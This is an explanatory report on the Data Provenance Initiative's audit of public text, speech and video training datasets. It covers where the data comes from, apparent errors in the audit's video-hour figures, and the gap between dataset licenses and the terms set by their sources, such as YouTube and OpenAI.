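# The Data Provenance Initiative's audit of text, speech and video training data

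## Which datasets were audited and how each was traced

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples released for training or testing models. Its provenance is where those examples came from, who made them into a dataset, and under what conditions. The Data Provenance Initiative is a collective of independent and academic researchers who volunteer to trace the provenance of public datasets, with support from a Mozilla fund. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the collective's largest audit, traced 3,916 datasets from 1990 to 2024 to find out where the data comes from, what legal restrictions it carries, and which countries and languages it represents. The paper appeared online in December 2024 and was published by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025.

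Records of where a dataset came from tend to get lost as it passes from one group to another. One group scrapes a website or pays people to write examples. Another reformats the result and uploads it to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Someone else then releases it with hundreds of other text datasets as a collection, and may put a new license on the whole. A developer who trains on the collection may not know that it contains test questions, personal details, or text whose owner has forbidden commercial use.

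Longpre and colleagues blame gaps in dataset documentation on the patchy adoption of standards that have existed for years. They also note that earlier audits had mostly looked at text, or at a single feature such as hateful content, while the newest models were also being trained on sound and video.

### The 2023 audit of text

The Initiative first audited only text. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 datasets in 44 collections. All were post-training datasets, which are used to teach an already trained language model to follow instructions or match people's preferences. MIT News reported that *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study.

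GitHub listed no license for 72% of the datasets, Hugging Face for 69%, and Papers with Code, a site that links papers to their code and data, for 70%. Annotators reduced the share without a license to about 31% by checking the original papers and repositories. The sites also labeled data more permissively than its makers had, in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistook the license on a repository's code for a license on the data. An audit that relied on the sites' labels would have got a large share of the licenses wrong, which is a strong reason to trace them by hand.

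The 2023 annotators recorded each dataset's sources, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, but not the sources' terms, with one exception. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' output to build competing models, and Mahari and colleagues treated this as a non-commercial license on datasets containing that output. They did so for simplicity, and acknowledged that the terms are a contract that may not bind people who never used OpenAI's service. In the newer audit, Longpre and colleagues record a dataset's license and its sources' terms in separate fields.

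### What went into the sample

Longpre and colleagues kept the old collections, doubled the number of text datasets, and added speech and video.

| | Datasets | Size | Sources | Creators | Creators' countries | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3,717, in 108 collections | 2.1 trillion tokens | 713 | 534 | 60 | 1994–2024 |
| Speech | 95 | 775,000 hours | 51 | 124 | 29 | 1990–2024 |
| Video | 104 | 1.13 million hours | 44 | 101 | 23 | 2009–2024 |
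| All | 3,916 | | 798 | 659 | 67 | 1990–2024 |

A token is a word or part of one. A source is the website, recording, archive or AI model from which a dataset's content came, and a creator is an organization that released the dataset. Sources and creators can appear in more than one modality, or kind of data, so the source and creator columns add up to more than their totals. The count of text datasets varies slightly within the paper and is 3,713 in the methods section.

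For text, the audit again covers only post-training data. It excludes pretraining text, the web pages, books and code from which a language model first learns, so the 2.1 trillion tokens don't indicate what a model is trained on at that stage. The authors prioritized popular Hugging Face datasets that appeared between 2022 and April 2024. They reviewed the site's most downloaded language datasets each month from April to July 2024, added the data behind popular open models, and searched survey papers. To extend coverage beyond English, they drew on catalogs of Southeast Asian, Arabic and Indian-language data and on the Aya Collection, a large multilingual set. Language-model experts then added datasets they thought were missing.

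The audit included a speech dataset if automatic speech recognition, the conversion of speech into written words, was one of its primary tasks. It excluded datasets built mainly for synthesizing speech or identifying speakers, even if someone could have reused them for recognition. The authors chose this focus because large speech datasets are usually meant for recognition, they share a standard format of audio clips paired with text, and developers can adapt them to other tasks. Only hours with a transcript count toward the total, but the transcript can be machine-made. The authors searched Hugging Face, a survey list and OpenSLR, a site that hosts speech resources. On OpenSLR, they accepted well-documented datasets even if few people use them. They also looked for languages that their first searches had missed.

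The audit covered a wider range of tasks for video because public datasets for generating video from text were scarce. It included datasets for any popular video task, from recognizing actions to writing captions. Each dataset had to be published, highly cited, or downloaded at least 100 times on Hugging Face. The paper gives no threshold for "highly cited". Since publication alone is enough, a little-used academic dataset can qualify. A committee of outside experts suggested further datasets from the main computer-vision venues.

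Images are missing altogether. Longpre and colleagues leave them to future work, along with 3D shapes, tables and time series.

### Tracing one dataset: SQuAD

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, consists of questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. Many developers encounter it in larger collections such as Dynosaur, which repackages it with roughly a thousand other datasets. An annotator who starts from such a copy has to trace it back through repositories, websites and papers to the original material. The annotators were AI researchers who work with the kind of data they audited, and they followed a license procedure that the Initiative had designed with legal experts in 2023.

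1. The annotator gathers every license statement about SQuAD from GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code, the academic paper and the collection.
2. Among these, the annotator looks for a license that SQuAD's own authors gave to the data. A license on the accompanying code does not count, and neither does a Hugging Face label that somebody else uploaded. If nothing is left, the entry is "Unspecified".
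3. The annotator sorts the license by what it permits, above all whether it allows commercial use. Where a dataset has several licenses, the strictest decides.
4. The annotator identifies the sources, here Wikipedia, and looks up the conditions that each attaches to its content. This is the step that the 2023 audit lacked. Again the strictest source sets the label for the whole dataset.
5. The annotator enters Stanford as the creator, because that is the affiliation on the paper. Wikipedia is a source only, although its volunteers wrote the passages. If researchers from a second university had signed the paper, both universities would count.

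The finished record also lists the release date, size, languages and tasks. For video, annotators noted whether a dataset was still online or had been taken down, usually for legal reasons. In 2023, Mahari and colleagues automated part of the work by having GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label the topics of each text dataset from a sample of 100 examples.

Under step 5, a dataset of Swahili news counts as American if a laboratory in California compiled it. This affects any statistic about who makes AI data.

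### How far to trust the sample

Text makes up 95% of the datasets, but much of this imbalance comes from how Longpre and colleagues count them. MegaWika, a text collection in 50 languages, counts as 50 datasets, and the Aya Collection, in 71 languages, counts as 71, while YODAS, a speech corpus in 149 languages, counts as one. A collection of hundreds of datasets would also repeat its compiler's name and country hundreds of times and distort the statistics, so most of their text charts count collections instead. Counted this way, the three modalities are nearly the same size, with 108 text collections, 95 speech datasets and 104 video datasets.

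Their license figures are different because they report text both by collection and by dataset, and a few collections hold most of the datasets. In the 2023 audit, five collections (xP3x, Flan, CommitPackFT and two versions of Tasksource) held 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets. With the addition of about a thousand from Dynosaur, six collections account for nearly three-quarters of all the text datasets in the newer audit. The collections also overlap, and Mahari and colleagues kept the duplicates on purpose because collections format and filter the same material differently. A percentage of "text datasets" therefore largely reflects what a few compilers chose to include, and it may count one popular dataset several times.

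Dataset sizes are also uneven, with YODAS alone supplying 370,000 of the 775,000 speech hours. Some of the hours listed for video datasets are implausible. The audit lists HD-VILA-100M at 372 hours, but the name refers to 100 million clips, which would then last about a hundredth of a second each. The true figure is probably closer to 372,000 hours, which would raise the video total by a third. The 240,000 hours listed for VidProm seem too high, because its just under 7 million AI-generated videos would then average two minutes each, when the video generators of the time typically made clips of a few seconds. The video total of 1.13 million hours is therefore a rough order of magnitude at best.

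For a speech dataset that has grown over several versions, the audit usually lists the release date of the first version with the contents of the latest. Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record themselves reading aloud, is listed under 2019 with the 31,000 hours and 124 languages of its seventeenth version. Any chart of the audit's speech data by year therefore counts some later recordings under 2019.

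The annotators' accuracy is harder to judge because Longpre and colleagues report no figure for agreement between annotators, the usual check in which two people label the same item independently. They credit a team of six with reviewing the text metadata but list no such team for speech or video. This hardly matters for a dataset's name or release year. It matters more for licenses and terms, because the documents are scattered and often ambiguous, and the 2023 audit found that uploaders often misread them. Experts presumably did better, but nobody has measured by how much.

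The text sample relies on Hugging Face downloads and on what experts could think of, so datasets that circulate elsewhere were less likely to be included. Longpre and colleagues name no Chinese hosting platform, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, among the places they searched. Download counts are also only loosely related to how many models people trained on a dataset, and Longpre and colleagues concede that they have limited insight into how often anyone uses these datasets.

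The auditors used separate rules for each modality because, they argue, the communities differ. Text datasets are often hosted on Hugging Face and repackaged for general-purpose training, while speech and video datasets mostly are neither, so a single protocol would have missed much of what matters in at least one field. That is a fair reason to search in different places, but comparisons between modalities are harder to support because the rules also favor different kinds of datasets. The speech search deliberately included little-used datasets and under-served languages, and the video search had no equivalent step. If speech turns out to have a wider spread of creators than video in some respect, part of the difference may come from the search. Comparisons within one modality are more reliable, though even there the audit covers a curated list of prominent datasets, not a random sample.

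### The released data and tools

Longpre and colleagues released their annotations and analysis code, so other researchers can recount the datasets under different rules. The Initiative's main tool for developers, the Data Provenance Explorer, dates from the 2023 audit. It is a website, with a code repository, where developers can filter datasets by license and other properties and download the ones that fit. The filter is useful because most collections do not mark which of their parts allow commercial use. The tool also generates a "Data Provenance Card" for the selection, a kind of bibliography that lists the datasets and their makers, licenses and languages. Mahari and colleagues stress that the license entries reflect their best efforts and are not legal advice.

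The Data Provenance Initiative also hosts a question-and-answer version of the human-annotated datasets in SEACrowd, the Southeast Asian catalog, on Hugging Face. The hosted version's license field is "unknown", presumably because it combines datasets from many creators with different license terms.

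## Where the data comes from: the web, YouTube and AI-generated material

Longpre and colleagues sorted the datasets' content by source and added up the tokens or hours for each year. They found that since 2019 the web, social media and AI models have overtaken more curated sources such as audiobooks, films and recordings made for research. By 2024, YouTube supplied 69% of the speech hours and 71% of the video hours. Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied more than 1 trillion of the 2.1 trillion text tokens.

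These figures are all shares of volume, so a few very large datasets determine them. The audit's video datasets commonly contain less than 100 hours and its speech datasets between 100 and 1,000, but the largest of each contain hundreds of thousands of hours.

### Two datasets behind the speech figures

Speech researchers used to rely on phone calls, audiobooks and people they recruited to talk or read aloud. Fisher, a 2004 collection of telephone conversations, has 12,000 speakers and about 2,000 hours of speech. The audit lists no larger speech dataset from before 2019. Longpre and colleagues report that internet video has replaced these sources since 2018. Phone calls now rank last among the paper's eleven sources of speech.

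The change was abrupt because one dataset caused most of it. The audit lists CoNASE, the Corpus of North American Spoken English, under 2019 with 154,000 hours. All the speech datasets listed for earlier years add up to about 10,700. YODAS (YouTube-Oriented Dataset for Audio and Speech) followed in 2023 with 370,000 hours. Both datasets come from YouTube, and together they hold about 68% of all the speech hours in the audit, nearly all of YouTube's 69% share.

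Without these two datasets, YouTube would supply only about 11,000 of the remaining 251,000 hours, or roughly 4%. The largest dataset left would be Multilingual LibriSpeech, with 50,000 hours of audiobooks. YouTube's large share of the speech data therefore reflects the choices of the two biggest collectors, not of most people who build speech datasets. Those two choices still matter to a developer who needs speech in bulk, because no other dataset in the audit is close to either in size.

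Longpre and colleagues also write that YouTube provides "nearly 1M hours each" of speech and video. The speech figure can't be right, because the audit contains only 775,000 hours of speech from all sources. Their percentages work out to about 535,000 hours of speech and 800,000 hours of video.

### Why video researchers use YouTube

Video datasets made the same shift to YouTube a few years earlier. Those that the audit lists before 2014 total less than 10,000 hours. Three larger datasets taken from YouTube followed, with 106,000 hours in Sports-1M (2014), 350,000 in YouTube-8M (2016) and 134,000 in HowTo100M (2019).

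*Advancing High-Resolution Video-Language Representation with Large-Scale Video Transcriptions* (Xue, Hang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Microsoft Research Asia built a dataset, HD-VILA-100M, from YouTube videos. The team wanted clips paired with sentences, so that a model could learn how the two relate. Paying people to describe clips is slow and expensive, and MSR-VTT, a well-known dataset made that way, has only 40 hours of video. YouTube videos often come with subtitles, so the team used those instead. It listed 14 million videos from popular channels and two earlier YouTube datasets, kept those with a sharp enough picture and an English transcript, and capped each category, such as sports or music, at 30,000 hours. Software then split the subtitles into sentences and cut the videos to match. The finished dataset has 103 million clips from 3.3 million videos.

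The subtitles are a rough substitute for descriptions. YouTube generates many of them automatically, often without punctuation, and people in a video don't necessarily talk about what is on screen. Xue and colleagues call the match between video and language somewhat weak, and chose a training method that could benefit from a large quantity of data.

AI-generated video took far more computing to collect in 2024. *VidProM* (Wang and Yang, 2024) gathered 1.67 million prompts that users had typed into the public chat channels of Pika, a commercial video generator. It collected Pika's clips and also ran every prompt through three open models, which took about 50,600 hours of GPU time. At that rate, an hour of video took nearly 20 hours of GPU time.

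### Errors in the video hours

Longpre and colleagues credit VidProM with a large shift in where video data comes from, and they rank AI-generated material as the second-largest source of video after YouTube. Both claims depend on their figure of 240,000 hours for VidProM, which is evidently a number of minutes entered as hours. Wang and Yang give the clip lengths as 3 seconds for Pika, 2 seconds for two of the open models and 1.6 seconds for the third. The clips total 14.4 million seconds, which is 3,995 hours, or 239,688 minutes.

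Measurements by a separate group also show that the clips are short. Ji, Lin and colleagues (*Distinguish Any Fake Videos*, 2024) used 1.12 million VidProM clips to train a detector of AI-generated video. None of the generated clips in their dataset has more than 72 frames, which is three seconds at 24 frames per second.

Three other large entries are wrong as well.

| Dataset | Hours in the audit | Hours from the dataset's own paper | Likely cause |
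|---|---|---|---|
| HD-VILA-100M | 372 | 371,500 | "Thousand" left out |
| VidProM | 240,000 | 3,995 | Minutes entered as hours |
| HVU | 96,000 | At most about 1,600 | Minutes entered as hours |
| OpenVid-1M | 52,000 | 2,051 | Another dataset's figure |

Diba, Fayyaz and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Holistic Video Understanding*, report that HVU, a dataset of clips labelled by scene, object and action, has about 572,000 clips of no more than 10 seconds each. It therefore can't exceed about 1,600 hours, or 96,000 minutes. Nan, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *OpenVid-1M*, report 2,051 hours for OpenVid-1M, a dataset for training video generators, and 52,000 hours for WebVid-10M, an older dataset they compare it with. The auditors probably copied the wrong line, though this is a guess. The audit may also contain smaller errors. It lists 7,000 hours for HMDB, an early action-recognition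 dataset, but Diba and colleagues count 7,000 videos in it.

The errors seem to have affected the published percentages as well as the printed list. Based on the listed hours, YouTube-8M, HowTo100M, Sports-1M, HVU and OpenVid-1M make up 69% of the total, and smaller YouTube datasets would bring that to about 71%, the share that Longpre and colleagues report. If they had counted HD-VILA-100M in full, YouTube's share would have been well above 71%.

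Correcting the four entries barely changes the total, but it greatly changes some datasets' shares of it. The listed hours add up to 1.07 million, somewhat less than the 1.13 million stated in the paper. After correction they would add up to 1.06 million, because the hours missing from HD-VILA-100M nearly offset the excess in the other three. VidProM drops from 22% of the listed hours to 0.4%, which makes it less than a third the size of WebVid, a set of clips from stock-footage sites.

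YouTube's share rises above 90%, because HD-VILA-100M, YouTube-8M, HowTo100M and Sports-1M, which contain only YouTube videos, would alone supply 91% of the corrected hours. Applying the same corrections to the paper's stated total and its 71% YouTube share gives 92% to 96%, depending on how much of OpenVid-1M the auditors had assigned to YouTube. These corrected shares were calculated for this report, and Longpre and colleagues have not published them. If they are right, the audit understated how much public video data depends on YouTube, and AI-generated video was a negligible source in 2024.

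Even the corrected hours overstate the amount of distinct YouTube video, because they count some footage more than once. Diba and colleagues built HVU mainly from clips in YouTube-8M and two other datasets. Xue and colleagues drew partly on the YouTube-8M list to build HD-VILA-100M. Panda-70M is a selection from HD-VILA-100M, and OpenVid-1M takes many of its clips from Panda-70M. The auditors also counted the same videos again when someone had annotated them for a new task.

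The audit leaves out some very large video datasets. Nan and colleagues list InternVid at 760,000 hours and Panda-70M at 166,000. Adding InternVid alone, which also comes from YouTube, would raise the audit's video total by about 70%. Its absence is hard to explain by the selection rules, which admitted datasets only a few hours long.

### Wikipedia and AI-generated text

Social media is much less important for text, where it ranks eighth of the paper's ten sources by tokens, behind encyclopedias, news sites, the general web, code, AI-generated text, books and government documents. Speech and video data increasingly come from social media, which includes YouTube, but the evidence for the same trend in text is weak.

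A few very large collections must make up most of the text total too. The most common size for a text collection in the audit is between 100 million and 1 billion tokens. It would take more than a thousand collections of that size to reach the trillion tokens that encyclopedias supply, and the audit has only 108 text collections. MegaWika, which offers Wikipedia material, is an obvious candidate for one of the largest, but Longpre and colleagues don't list tokens for individual collections. The size of a collection also doesn't show how much of it gets used, because a developer who is teaching a model to follow instructions can take just a small part.

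Synthetic text, which is written by AI models, grew faster than any other kind. In 2020 there was less than a thousandth as much synthetic text as encyclopedia text. By 2024 there was about a tenth as much, or over 100 billion tokens. It made up roughly 5% of all the text in the audit and was the fifth-largest source.

OpenAI made four of the five models used most often to generate the synthetic datasets. ChatGPT, in versions that the datasets' makers did not specify, produced material for 15.0% of them, GPT-4 for 14.4%, GPT-3 for 8.3% and GPT-3.5-Turbo for 4.9%. The other model is BART, with 10.1%, a much smaller model that Facebook released in 2019. These are shares of datasets, not tokens, so a model used for many small datasets ranks high. The figures stop in 2024, and the models that people use to generate data have changed since.

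Synthetic datasets have longer turns than natural ones, and fewer of them include classification or translation. A turn, or one message in an exchange, averages 1,065 tokens in natural datasets and 1,756 in synthetic ones. Classification, in which the model picks a label such as "positive" or "negative", appears in 88.1% of natural datasets and 66.3% of synthetic ones. Translation appears in 72.4% and 22.9%, respectively. Longpre and colleagues describe a shift toward longer, open-ended and creative tasks.

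Part of this difference comes from when the datasets were made. Many natural datasets began as academic tests with short, fixed answers, and compilers later rewrote them as instructions. People started generating large amounts of data with chatbots only after 2022, when they wanted models that could hold a conversation. The audit's figures therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from using an AI model and how much from wanting a different kind of data. The translation figure probably also reflects how a few multilingual collections, such as xP3x, divide their material into hundreds of datasets. When counted by collection, translation is only the ninth most common task for text.

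Longpre and colleagues worry about the risks of the newer sources. They cite earlier research that web pages, and especially users' posts and videos, are more likely to contain personal details and copyrighted work, which a model can later reproduce. Developers try to filter this material out but often miss some. Social media also has more abuse and falsehood, and traces can survive the training meant to make a model behave well. Synthetic data can reduce some of these problems but introduces others. The auditors recorded where data came from but did not check it for private or false content, so this part of their argument relies on other people's measurements.

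### What companies train on

The audit covers only public data, and the companies with the strongest models don't publish their training data. Longpre and colleagues say they can't tell how far proprietary data fills the gaps in public data. They add that the sources of training data for recent video generators are often undocumented. Creators have sued Nvidia and OpenAI, alleging that the companies trained models on YouTube videos.

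Two laws now require some disclosure of training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary covers twelve topics, including how the developer acquired the data, whether it includes copyrighted or private material, and whether any of it is synthetic. The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the California law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

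In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) calls early compliance with these mandates "broad and vague" at best and uses OpenAI's statement as the example. OpenAI lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets from third parties, synthetic data, and data from human labelers and users. A copyright holder can't learn from this whether OpenAI used a particular work. Orr also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which in December 2025 still found training data among the most opaque aspects of AI systems.

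The internet, AI models and paid workers are on OpenAI's list, and Longpre and colleagues found all three as sources in public datasets. The list also includes licensed archives and users' own conversations, which companies have little reason to release. It has no quantities, so outsiders cannot tell whether these private sources are a small supplement or a large part of the whole. The 71% for video, and the corrected 90% and more, describe the material available to researchers and developers who depend on public data, and should not be read as estimates of what any company's video model learned from.

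Orr doubts that longer lists would solve the problem. Companies' web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, have to decide which pages to fetch first, and earlier research found that these choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites of established institutions. A list of contents doesn't explain the choices or give anyone a way to contest them. The same objection applies to the audit, which records that a dataset came from YouTube but not why its makers chose those videos. For some public datasets, readers can look up the reasons. Xue and colleagues, for example, describe the channels, filters and caps they used, but the company summaries include no comparable account.

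### YouTube and Google's position

Google owns YouTube and also builds AI models. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies' power, commented on this conflict of interest in MIT Technology Review's December 2024 report on the audit. The AI Now Institute's excerpt, *This Is Where the Data to Build AI Comes From*, describes Google's advantage as "massive" and raises the question of how the company will make the data available to competitors. Myers West adds that data is not a natural resource and reflects the intentions of whoever produces it.

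The audit's own team made a similar point in Mozilla Foundation's *AI Training Can Undermine the Open Web*. They argue that text is spread across the web, whereas a huge share of public video sits on YouTube and Vimeo. These platforms can act as gatekeepers because their terms can bar outside crawlers even from videos whose makers have allowed reuse. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, uses the case of Google's search monopoly to argue more broadly that market power comes less from holding a large stock of data than from shaping how future data is generated and who gets access to it. This applies well to YouTube, because people keep uploading videos and a competitor's old copy goes out of date.

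So far Google's control of YouTube has not kept researchers out. A team at Microsoft, one of Google's main competitors, collected HD-VILA-100M, and *VideoUFO* (2025) added 1.09 million YouTube clips. Its creators searched only through YouTube's official interface and only for videos under a Creative Commons license, which permits reuse. This is more careful than scraping, but it works only while Google keeps the interface open.

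The corrected hours strengthen the case that outsiders have no other source of public video on this scale. It is harder to establish whether Google has gained from this. That depends on how much YouTube video its own models are trained on and whether competitors obtain the same video anyway, through licensing deals or by ignoring YouTube's terms, and the audit has no data on either.

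## Licenses on datasets and restrictions from their sources

When a research group downloads YouTube videos, adds captions and publishes the result as a dataset, it picks a license for the dataset, but YouTube's terms of service also apply to the videos. Longpre and colleagues use "license" for the conditions that a dataset's creators attach to it, and "terms" for the conditions that its sources attach to their content or output.

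Legally, a license is permission from the copyright owner, while terms of service are a contract between a platform and its users. The group in this example doesn't own the videos, so no license it puts on the dataset can give anyone permission to use them.

### The labels and the strictest-source rule

The auditors found 55 different licenses and sorted them into three groups. The commercial group covers licenses that allow commercial use, along with public-domain data, which needs no license. The non-commercial or academic group covers licenses that don't allow commercial use. The unspecified group covers datasets whose license is unclear or for which the auditors could find no license.

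For terms, each source gets one of four labels:

- Unrestricted: the source has a license that allows commercial use, such as Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY), or states that its data is open for broad use.
- Unspecified: the auditors found no information about restrictions.
- Source closed: the source forbids commercial use, crawling, AI development, or use in general.
- Model closed: an AI model produced some or all of the data, and its terms forbid using the output commercially, to develop a competing model, or in general.

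Each dataset gets the strictest label among its sources. Both closed labels are stricter than unspecified, which is stricter than unrestricted. The published figures merge the two closed labels into one, "restricted".

Suppose a university releases a dataset of 100 million tokens under the Apache license, which allows commercial use. Of these, 99 million come from websites that publish under CC BY, and GPT-4 generated the other million. OpenAI's clause against competing models makes GPT-4 a closed source, so all 100 million tokens count as restricted, although only 1% came from GPT-4.

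The rule suits a cautious developer who downloads the whole dataset and can't pick out the GPT-4 text, but it is a poor measure of how much content is restricted. According to the audit's abstract, over 80% of the source content carries non-commercial restrictions, but the figures behind this count all the content of any dataset with at least one restricted source. "Non-commercial" is also imprecise, because a ban on crawling affects a university as much as a company, and a clause against competing models leaves many commercial uses unrestricted.

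### How much of the data is restricted

Non-commercial licenses cover 25% of text datasets, 33% of speech datasets and 32% of video datasets. Restrictions from sources are far more common when measured by tokens or hours. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of tokens or hours first, then the percentage of datasets.

| License | Terms | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Restricted | 73.0 / 45.2 | 54.2 / 7.4 | 21.5 / 25.0 |
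| Commercial | Unspecified | 0.0 / 6.5 | 13.3 / 18.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Commercial | Unrestricted | under 0.1 / 4.5 | 5.4 / 27.4 | 0.6 / 7.7 |
| Unspecified | Restricted | 5.7 / 17.3 | 0.5 / 6.3 | 43.9 / 23.1 |
| Unspecified | Other | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.4 / 7.4 | 0.2 / 12.5 |
| Non-commercial | Restricted | 21.1 / 25.0 | 23.9 / 9.5 | 33.7 / 22.1 |
| Non-commercial | Other | 0.0 / 0.3 | 2.2 / 23.2 | 0.1 / 9.6 |
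| All licenses | Restricted | 99.8 / 87.5 | 78.6 / 23.2 | 99.1 / 70.2 |

Under the strictest-source rule, 99.8% of the text tokens are in datasets labeled as restricted. These datasets must include nearly all the encyclopedia text, even though Wikipedia's license allows commercial reuse, because encyclopedias supply more than 1 trillion of the 2.1 trillion tokens and only about 4 billion tokens are in datasets without a restricted source. Longpre and colleagues write that the restrictions on text often come from AI output. AI output makes up only about 5% of the tokens, but a small amount in each large dataset is enough to restrict the whole dataset.

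Few datasets have both a license and source terms that allow commercial use. The table's percentages work out to about 170 text datasets with at most 2 billion tokens in total, 26 speech datasets with about 42,000 hours, and 8 video datasets with about 7,000 hours. Common Voice, whose volunteers put their recordings in the public domain, probably supplies most of the speech. The true supply may be somewhat larger, because the auditors marked terms as "unspecified" when they found no statement either way.

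The errors in the recorded video hours also affect the video column. Correcting them would hardly lower the 99.1%, because YouTube's share would rise and YouTube forbids crawling. The split between licenses is less certain, because HD-VILA-100M would account for about a third of the corrected hours and could shift a large share of them to another row.

### Why speech looks different

Speech is the least restricted of the three modalities by dataset count, with 22 of 95 datasets restricted. Measured by hours, 78.6% of speech data is restricted, slightly below the "over 80%" that the abstract gives for all three modalities.

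Most of the gap comes from YODAS, the largest speech dataset, which takes its 370,000 hours from YouTube. Its license allows commercial use, but YouTube's terms forbid crawling. It must therefore belong to the 54.2% of speech hours with a commercial license and restricted terms, and it makes up nearly nine-tenths of them. Without YODAS, that share would fall to about 12%, and the restricted share of all speech hours would fall from 78.6% to about 59%. Also leaving out CoNASE, the other very large YouTube dataset, would lower the restricted share to about a third.

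Most speech datasets are recordings made or licensed for research, and their sources have no terms that forbid reuse. A developer who needs only a few hundred or a few thousand hours of speech therefore has far more datasets to choose from than one who needs more.

### Two sets of mismatch figures

Longpre and colleagues also measure how often a dataset's license conflicts with its sources' terms. In the main text, they report a mismatch for 79% of text tokens, 55% of speech hours and 65% of video hours, but in the appendix they give 73.0%, 55.0% and 21.6%.

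The main text counts restricted content whose license allows commercial use or is unspecified. For video, that is 21.5% plus 43.9%, or about 65%. The appendix counts only direct conflicts, where the license allows commercial use but the source's terms are restricted, or the reverse, so it excludes unspecified licenses. The two figures for speech agree by coincidence, because the main text adds 0.5% of hours with an unspecified license and the appendix adds 0.8% with a non-commercial license on unrestricted sources.

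The appendix's figures are better evidence that licenses mislead people. A developer who finds no license on a video dataset is uninformed but not misled. Even the reverse conflicts are doubtful, since creators who add their own annotations to open material can restrict those annotations to research use.

### Why text collections look stricter than their parts

Collections of text datasets seem much more restrictive than the datasets inside them. Commercial licenses cover 56.2% of text datasets, but only 6.3% at the level of collections. By tokens, the figures are 73.1% and 1.6%. The gap arises because a collection is classified by the strictest license among its datasets, so a collection with 99 commercially licensed datasets and one non-commercial dataset counts as non-commercial.

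The collection-level figures evidently count datasets rather than collections, with each dataset assigned the strictest license in its collection. One published figure is 0.3%, but a single collection out of 108 would be about 0.9%. The 84.8% listed as non-commercial at this level is therefore the share of datasets that belong to a collection with a non-commercial license, and it depends heavily on the few collections that hold most of the datasets.

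Longpre and colleagues conclude that 60% more datasets, and 75% more tokens, are commercially licensed when datasets are counted individually rather than by collection. In their tables, the commercially licensed shares rise by 50 and 71.5 percentage points. The 60 and 75 match the drop in non-commercial licenses, but some of the datasets that leave that category have an unspecified license, not a commercial one. Either set of numbers supports their practical point that collections contain a lot of commercially licensed text that developers can't easily separate from the rest.

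The totals for terms are identical at both levels, which is harder to explain. Restricted terms cover 87.5% of text datasets whether each dataset is given its own label or the strictest label in its collection. If terms varied within collections, using the strictest label should have raised the total, as it did for licenses.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors assigned terms once per collection and copied them to every dataset in it. More than 99% of the datasets in collections with a non-commercial license have restricted terms. These collections combine hundreds of academic datasets from different sources, so separate checks would be unlikely to give such a uniform result. If this explanation is right, a copy of SQuAD that uses only Wikipedia text could be marked restricted because another dataset in its collection contains AI output, and the 99.8% figure overstates the restrictions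 on text even further. Anyone could test this against the auditors' released annotations.

### Whether limits on AI output are enforceable

Longpre and colleagues consider it an open legal question whether licenses and terms can be enforced, and they don't propose one standard for all developers. They argue that a dataset's license deserves attention even if no court would enforce it, because the dataset's creators may understand best how sensitive the data is.

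*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) lists the limits that eight companies put on the use of their models or output. Google and OpenAI forbade using them to develop competing models. Microsoft forbade using data from its services to train or improve any other AI service. Meta at first barred developers from using Llama 2's output to improve other large language models, but dropped this rule with Llama 3.1 and instead asked that derivative models carry the Llama name.

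Henderson and Lemley first object that the companies probably don't own the model outputs they are trying to control. Under current US law, these outputs are largely not copyrightable, so the companies may have nothing to license. Several companies also disclaim ownership of the outputs or assign any rights to the user.

The remaining way to enforce the clauses is through contract law. A user who generates text with ChatGPT has accepted OpenAI's terms, but someone else who trains a model on that text after the user posts it online has not. Even against the user, some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law allows people to copy, though others might. Rules against anticompetitive contracts could also make the clauses unenforceable.

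As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI company that had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of such terms. The companies had only suspended some accounts. This is weak evidence about whether the terms are enforceable, since a company may have commercial reasons not to sue. Henderson and Lemley call enforceability uncertain.

The audit gives a dataset the same label whether a developer generated it with GPT-4 or only downloaded it, which matters a great deal for the text figures. If a dataset's only restricted source is an AI model, the label may reflect what the model's maker wants more than a legal limit on the developer.

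### YouTube's terms and the scraping suits

People who upload videos to YouTube keep ownership of them but give Google a license to reproduce, modify and display them for YouTube's "business", which may include training AI models. YouTube's terms forbid anyone else from crawling the site. Reddit and the programming forum Stack Overflow have also adopted restrictive terms in recent years, so the audit may label an older dataset by rules that didn't exist when its makers collected it.

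Most of the suits over YouTube data come from creators and record labels, who aren't trying to enforce YouTube's contract. Cole (2024), in *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation*, reports that the creator David Millette sued Nvidia in August 2024 for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, both under state law. Millette brought similar claims against OpenAI, which replied that federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state claims to equivalent rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of 'Carbon Copy' YouTube Scraping Lawsuit* (2024). In March 2025 a judge removed the state-law claims from a suit by YouTube creators against OpenAI, without opposition from the creators, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

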